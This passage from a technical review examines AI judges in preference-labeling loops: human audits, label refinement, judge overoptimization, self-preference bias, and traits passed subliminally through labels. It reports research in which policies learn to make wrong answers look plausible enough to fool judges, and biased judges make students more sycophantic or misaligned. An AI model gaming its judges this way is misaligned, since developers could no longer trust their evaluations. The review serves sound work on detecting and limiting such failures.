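The third plan corrects fewer errors than the first, but it also yields an estimate of how often unanimous judges are wrong, 6% give or take about 1.7 points. If 11 of the 12 errors it finds favored the longer answer, the developer would have good evidence of a length bias, since errors equally likely to favor either answer would produce a result that lopsided about three times in a thousand. The developer could then look for the same bias in the remaining 500 or so bad labels. Under the first plan, all 510 bad labels go into the next judge's training data, and the judges' agreement on them looks like a sign of quality.

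An audit of this kind needs several people to label each pair, because a single annotator who is wrong 5% of the time will disagree with the judges on about 10% of unanimous pairs when the judges are wrong on only 6%. Comparing rounds also takes a larger sample. With 200 pairs per round, a rise from 6% to 9% is barely larger than the sampling error, but with 2,000 it would be clear.

New kinds of answers are also worth having people label, even when the judges agree about them. If the policy starts ending every reply with a bulleted summary, the judges may all like it before anyone has checked whether people do. Anthropic's approach covered this case automatically because crowdworkers compared whatever the latest policies wrote. When a developer picks items in some other way, the overall share of human labels can be misleading. If people label 20% of all pairs but none about medical advice,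 the human share for medical advice is zero, and the error rate on that topic follows the top row of the earlier table.

### Repairing the training data instead of the model

Human comparisons can also correct a policy's training data instead of serving as preference pairs. Ye and colleagues' iterative label refinement starts with example answers written by people or a weak model, many of which are wrong. The researchers split the examples in half and train one model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the other half, so that it doesn't repeat mistakes it has memorized. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing one, and if the new answer wins, it can replace the old one.

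Each round replaces at most 15% of the examples, prioritizing the replacements the annotator is most confident about. The researchers then train a new model from the original weights on the repaired set. A bad comparison can therefore damage an example, but its effect on the weights doesn't carry over directly to the next round.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on math word problems, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests. They used small models as stand-ins for unreliable supervisors to train larger models. When both the examples and the comparisons were unreliable, several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement, and refinement did better in all four settings. The comparison favors refinement in one respect, because refinement reset the weights in each round while DPO continued from the previous policy. Ye and colleagues think this partly explains the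 result.

Replacing 15% of the examples in each round with the model's own answers, without any comparison, made performance worse, so even poor feedback was necessary. How poor it can be depends on the quality of the proposed answers. Ye and colleagues write that the data improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time, which holds if proposals are right at least as often as the existing examples. But suppose the examples are right 80% of the time and the proposals 60%, with independent errors. Among pairs where only one answer is right, the annotator must then pick it about 73% of the time to avoid making the data worse. If the examples are right 60% of the time and the proposals 70%, 40% is enough.

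The requirement can therefore rise as the data get better, and a small human study hints at this. Ye and colleagues paid workers to write 1,000 answers, with one to two minutes for each, and to compare answers in 30 seconds to a minute. One worker described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another chose the model's correct explanation instead. In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of questions, but they did so less often in the second. Either the new answers were no longer reliably better, or they had become harder to assess in the time allowed.

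A 70-billion-parameter model improved steadily over the two rounds of refinement, while DPO either improved slowly or rose quickly and then leveled off. Where GPT-4o did the scoring, a preference for length may have helped refinement, because the workers' hurried answers were shorter than typical model answers. That preference can't explain the gains on math and database queries, which the researchers scored against correct answers.

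The human results most resembled the simulations with bad examples and reliable comparisons. People under time pressure apparently wrote poor answers but still compared answers fairly well. If the same holds for a labeling loop, limited human time is better spent choosing between answers than writing them.

### Noisy, expensive and borrowed labels

The 5% human error rate in the earlier illustration is optimistic. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes and both groups made them at the same rate, each would be wrong about 24% of the time. Using that figure for e_H and keeping the other numbers unchanged, a loop with a human share of 50% would settle at 29% wrong labels instead of 8%. This is a pessimistic reading, since much of the disagreement was probably taste. But under the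 formula, human labels improve a round only if people make fewer mistakes than the judge does in that round. A developer with a good judge and careless annotators could therefore make the labels worse by adding human labels early on.

Human errors can also be systematic. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. Early in the project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so the human labels in a loop can reflect the habits of a small group.

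The most common objection to fresh human labels is the money and time they take. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated annotation as effective but expensive and slow. At one minute each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take one person about 12 years of full-time work, and they would probably take longer because the conversations averaged almost four turns.

Annotators may also copy their verdicts from a chatbot without telling the developer, which lowers the real human share but not the recorded one. Suppose the developer pays for a human share of 20%, but 30% of those labels come from a model with the same errors as the judge. The real share is then 14%, and with the earlier numbers the loop settles at 45% wrong labels instead of 22%. In contrast, open use of AI tools made Skywork's human labels more useful, though a model's errors could also influence them.

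Adding human preferences can lower a model's quality when several models learn from one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colors and one whose users preferred cool ones. Each model trained on a mixture of real images and preferred images, including preferred images from the other model. The researchers then gave the first model 2,000 more preferred images per round, which raised the share of preferred images in its training data from 50% to 60%.

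The second model's images improved the first model's score with its own users when they made up no more than 30% of the first model's generated images. Above that share, the score fell. Many of the added images had won because the second model's users liked cool colors, so they pulled the first model toward the wrong preference. Both models had settled into a stable state by then, so checking for stability would not have revealed the problem. In the setting where the two models depended on each other most, neither learned to please its users, and extra selection barely helped.

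They use a worked example to make a stronger claim, that selection can backfire even when it pushes a model in a direction that would improve its score. The example links a caption writer to an image generator, and their interaction reverses the effect at the stable point. With the example's numbers, however, each round of training would move the two models further from that point, so they would never reach it. The image experiment, whose models did settle, is better evidence of a practical risk.

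That experiment used color-based formulas in place of human users, so it shows the effect of conflicting preferences, not human error. A chatbot developer could face the same conflict if it added public preference data from another company's users or judges. Recording who chose each answer and which models' answers they compared would let the developer separate its own users' labels from the rest before increasing the share of human labels.

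## Frozen judges, rotating judges and mixed panels

Developers can try to control errors by changing how they use AI judges instead of buying human labels in every round. They can keep one judge fixed while the policy trains, swap judges from round to round, or combine verdicts from judges from different companies. Researchers have tested fixed judges and panels, but mostly over a few rounds.

### How a frozen judge loses accuracy

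A frozen judge's standards can't move, which rules out the score inflation in the Meta-Rewarding experiment.

A frozen judge can still become less accurate because the answers it grades change. To measure this on math problems, Zhou kept copies of three judges from before training and showed them the policy's wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter copy accepted 44% of the wrong answers written before training and 93% of those written after one round, going from the strictest of the three to the most lenient.

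*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as a decline, over the course of training, in how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. Its experiments trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve only about 66% of the problems itself. The policy soon did better than that. The paper reports that the decline was smaller when two copies of the policy argued against each other in front of the judge.

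Researchers call the general problem reward-model overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained policies against reward models of several sizes and scored the same answers with a separate reference model that stood in for the truth. The gap between the two scores widened predictably as training pushed harder. They described the true score with two coefficients, α for the early gain and β for the loss that builds up. The simplest curve of this kind is:

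true reward = d × (α − β × d)

*d* is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength in earlier formulas. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10, while the judge's score is still rising. Under continual training, *d* can grow with every round, so many rounds of light optimization against a frozen judge can pass the peak just as one long run can.

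*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels but found no clean law for its effect, and that later experiments found the same rise and fall in DPO, which has no separate reward model. It sets separate limits on how far a policy may move and on the number of labels, and studies the best performance a policy can reach within both. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests how the capacity of a judge that writes out its verdicts affects policies trained with repeated rounds of DPO on its choices. It ranks the resulting policies with AI evaluators, so the rankings depend partly on the evaluators' preferences.

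### An external judge against self-judging

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares an outside judge with a model that judges itself. For the first round of training, the team used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the policy, to choose the preference pairs in place of the policy itself. The policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 25.47% to 24.63%, whereas self-judging raised it to 27.85%. The team suspects that Starling's preference for long answers caused the poor result.

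This is weak evidence against external judges in general. It covers one reward model and one round, and the 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about two points on a test of 805 prompts. Self-judging also had problems after that round, as described earlier.

The team also compared its final model with one trained by SPPO, which starts from the same Llama model and also runs for several rounds, but takes its labels from an external reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. SPPO reached 38.77% and Meta-Rewarding reached 39.44%, a difference within the noise. The benchmark may slightly favor SPPO because GPT-4 does the scoring and SPPO's reward model was trained partly on GPT-4 data.

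Neither comparison isolates the effect of freezing, because the judges also differed in size, training data and scoring method. A clean test would start two loops from the same model, let the judge change in one, and keep the original judge in the other.

### Rotating judges

If a frozen judge fails because the policy learns its quirks, a developer might replace the judge before the policy has learned too many of them. I found no experiment that swaps judges during training. The closest practice is in *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training models that use software tools. It picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that the policy can't fit one fixed wording. The same model still does all the judging, so a bias toward long answers would probably remain. *AgentTune* also caps the score at 0.2, whatever the judge's opinion, when an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents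 it is supposed to draw on.

The earlier arithmetic on headings suggests what rotation would do. Each exact update multiplies the odds of a feature by e^(bonus/β), where β is again the penalty strength. Suppose judge A gives headings a bonus of 0.1, judge B ignores them, and judge C subtracts 0.1, while all three give long answers a bonus of 0.1. With β at 0.1, three rounds would change the odds as follows.

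| Arrangement | Odds of headings | Odds of a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A in every round | × 20 | × 20 |
| A, then B, then C | × 1 | × 20 |
| Average of all three in every round | × 1 | × 20 |
| A, then B, then C, with reset training | × 0.37 | × 2.7 |

Under continual training, rotation has the same effect as averaging the three judges' scores, but uses a third of the judge calls. Preferences that differ between judges average out, while shared preferences remain. Under reset training, the final model reflects only the last judge, so rotation averages nothing. This calculation assumes that the judges score on the same scale and that training reaches the optimum, and real runs meet neither condition exactly.

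The rationale for mixed panels comes from reward-model ensembles. A developer trains several reward models on the same preference data, usually from different random starts. The models tend to agree on answers that resemble the data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their scores serves as an estimate of uncertainty, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. The developer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. Rotation doesn't provide this check, because only one judge scores each answer.

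Ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, according to Zhou's summary of studies by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). If every member learned from labels that favored length, every member will favor length, and their scores will be close together even where they should differ widely.

Refreshing a judge with new human labels has more support than rotating among existing AI judges. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the analysis by Gao and colleagues indicates that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the last. Rotation adds no new human information, so it can't be expected to help as much.

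### Judges that favor their own kind

Outside judges are used partly to avoid self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured it in 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. A strong model may pick its own answer because the answer is better, so they compared only answers of nearly equal quality, as scored by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

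Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to neutral. The scores ran from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 scored +0.024 and +0.226, so a developer can't assume that a judge's successor has the same bias. The method depends on two scoring models correctly identifying equal answers, and they agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). When the researchers asked judges to compare answers on five separate qualities before giving a verdict, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

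A judge may also favor answers from its own developer's models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model's answers by comparing different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%. The bias was therefore about 7.6 points for both. It was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7, and the bias remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts. Measuring how much more often each judge picks its own model's answers than other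 answers gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but this mostly reflects the fact that Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

The makeup of a panel can change who wins. When one judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Some of that difference may come from unstable verdicts, since 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

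These measurements apply only in part to a labeling loop. In most loops, one policy writes both answers in a pair, so a judge's preference for the policy's family doesn't favor either one. Familiarity could still affect the judge's choice. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token in same-family answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and that judges tended to support the answer they found more predictable. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't treat this as proof of cause. If judges in a loop behave the same way, a judge from the policy's own family would favor the policy's most typical answers, which would add to homogenization. Family preference would act directly only where pairs mix answers from several developers' models, as in much public preference data.

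### Panels whose members share errors

A cross-family panel removes an error only if most of its members don't make it. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some also train on other companies' model outputs, so their models probably share some mistakes.

Zhou's math experiments, described earlier, support this, because training produced wrong answers that fooled judges from three families at once. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 had fooled none of them before. Zhou explains this with a theorem. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Then a more plausible wrong answer is at least as likely to pass under any voting rule in which an extra "accept" never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Requiring unanimity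 instead of a majority makes the panel stricter, but the policy can still gain by making its wrong answers look more plausible.

How much the judges' errors overlap determines how much a panel is worth. A standard formula converts *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In Zhou's data, the three judges' mistaken acceptances were correlated at 0.29 to 0.38, so the panel was equivalent to between 1.7 and 1.9 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.3, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent judges. Awuni and colleagues cite a paper by Kohli (2026) whose title reports a similar result, "Nine judges, two effective votes".

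A panel that accepts an answer only when all its judges agree can still pass fewer wrong answers than its strictest judge, even when the judges' errors are correlated. Before any training, Zhou showed three judges from two model families the wrong programs that a small Qwen model had written for a set of programming problems. The small model itself accepted 44.5% of them, Gemma 3 12B accepted 60.0%, and a larger Qwen model accepted 25.7%. All three accepted the same 16.4%, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent.

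Replacing the judge with one from another family has a similar partial effect. Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, which overstated the policy's accuracy by 40 points at the end of training (±9 between runs), compared with 74 points when the judge was the policy's own model. But by the identity given earlier, the Llama judge would have overstated the untrained policy's accuracy by about 33 points. Training may therefore have added little to the Llama judge's errors, which would mean the judge was inaccurate but harder to exploit, although the 40-point and 33-point figures come from test sets of different sizes.

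Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to write feedback on short stories, a task with no answer key. The reward was the average score from three small reward models, which scored whether the feedback addressed the story's main problem, whether it was specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. Both people and language models judged the resulting policies better than strong baselines, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

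All three reward models in that design had the same architecture and learned from one set of 1,920 human-rated examples, so they were not a cross-family panel. They divided the scoring and did not serve as checks on one another. Stahl and colleagues did use a panel of large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but only to evaluate the results. On their own human ratings, the reward models' scores correlated with overall quality at 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of language-model judges. On this task, training on a modest amount of relevant human data worked at least as well as adding judges. The experiment trained each policy once, against fixed judges, and did not use the policies as labelers.

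### Traits that travel without being mentioned

A judge can also pass on a trait that no reader would notice in the labels, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for one animal, writes number sequences or code unrelated to that trait. A student model fine-tuned on this data takes on the trait, even after the researchers filter the data. The effect is strongest when the two models share an architecture, and earlier work traced it to a shared starting point. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which makes the student more like the teacher in other ways too.

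This matters for loops because the judge and the policy often begin as the same model. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone could pass a trait from the judge to the student. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and the researchers gave the judge a prompt saying that it loved cats. They marked as preferred the sequence whose probability under the judge rose most with this instruction, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least.

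After DPO on these pairs, the student's measured preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than that of a control model. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower. The shift in the direction of the labels was larger for lions than for cats, and the result was weakest for pandas. Each trained student then wrote new sequences, which the same frozen, biased judge labeled for a second round. The effect grew in some cases, so freezing the judge did not prevent it from passing on a trait it already had.

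*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) also found the effect in reinforcement learning. The students, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote invented words or lists of numbers, and the reward was the probability that a judge with a favorite animal assigned to the text. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge favored a different animal, and measured how far apart the two students' preferences moved.

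The trait transferred in 17 of the 48 set-ups at a strict threshold for false discoveries. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the students' actual answers barely changed. Kim and Choi also identified what carried the trait. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their favorite animal's name, and to numbers of a particular size. In further runs with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' answers did take on the judge's disposition.

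Judges from the other model family also had the animal preference, but it raised the scores of different strings. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges, or from some judges that had the same base model but had acquired the preference from different data. This is the best evidence for using an outside judge, though the effects are so small that some transfer could have gone undetected.

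A judge from another family isn't a complete defense either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a teacher model with a biasing prompt to select pairs from ordinary preference data. DPO on those pairs made five student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on randomly selected pairs. Four of the five were unrelated to the teacher. Lists of numbers contain little that two model families would interpret the same way, but preference data consists of real answers, so the selected pairs may contain slight patterns of tone or agreement that any model can learn. That would explain the difference, but no experiment has tested it.

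Both experiments with animal preferences scored answers by the judge's probabilities instead of asking it for a grade. CREAM scores answers in a similar way, so it is more exposed to the effect than a loop in which the judge writes out a score from one to five.

### Costs and remaining errors

| Safeguard | Judge calls per verdict | Errors it addresses | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 1 | Changing standards, score inflation | The copy's biases and hidden traits |
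| Frozen judge from another family | 1 | Changing standards, some self-preference and hidden traits | The outside judge's own biases |
| Rotating judges | 1 | Tastes that differ between judges (untested) | Shared tastes |
| Ensemble of reward models | One per model, but the models can be small | Random errors in training each one | Errors in the shared labels |
| Cross-family panel | One per family, or two with both orders | One family's tastes and mistakes | Mistakes that the families share |

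A frozen copy is the cheapest, since it needs only the memory to keep a second model loaded. Panels cost more, but far less than people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two leading commercial models to score 2,000 answers, about two cents per score, and estimate that having three people score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At two cents each, the 385,000 gradings in one round of Meta-Rewarding would cost about $7,500, and a panel of three model families would cost three times as much. At the estimated human rates, having three people score each of the round's 35,000 answers once would cost $87,500 to $131,000.

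Extra calls to judges don't always add information. Awuni and colleagues had four judges read each pair of answers in both orders, for eight calls per pair. Gemma chose a different winner on 78.8% of pairs when the order changed, which would mean that it picked whichever answer came first about 88% of the time. If a panel showed Gemma each pair only once, Gemma's vote would mostly reflect the order of the answers.
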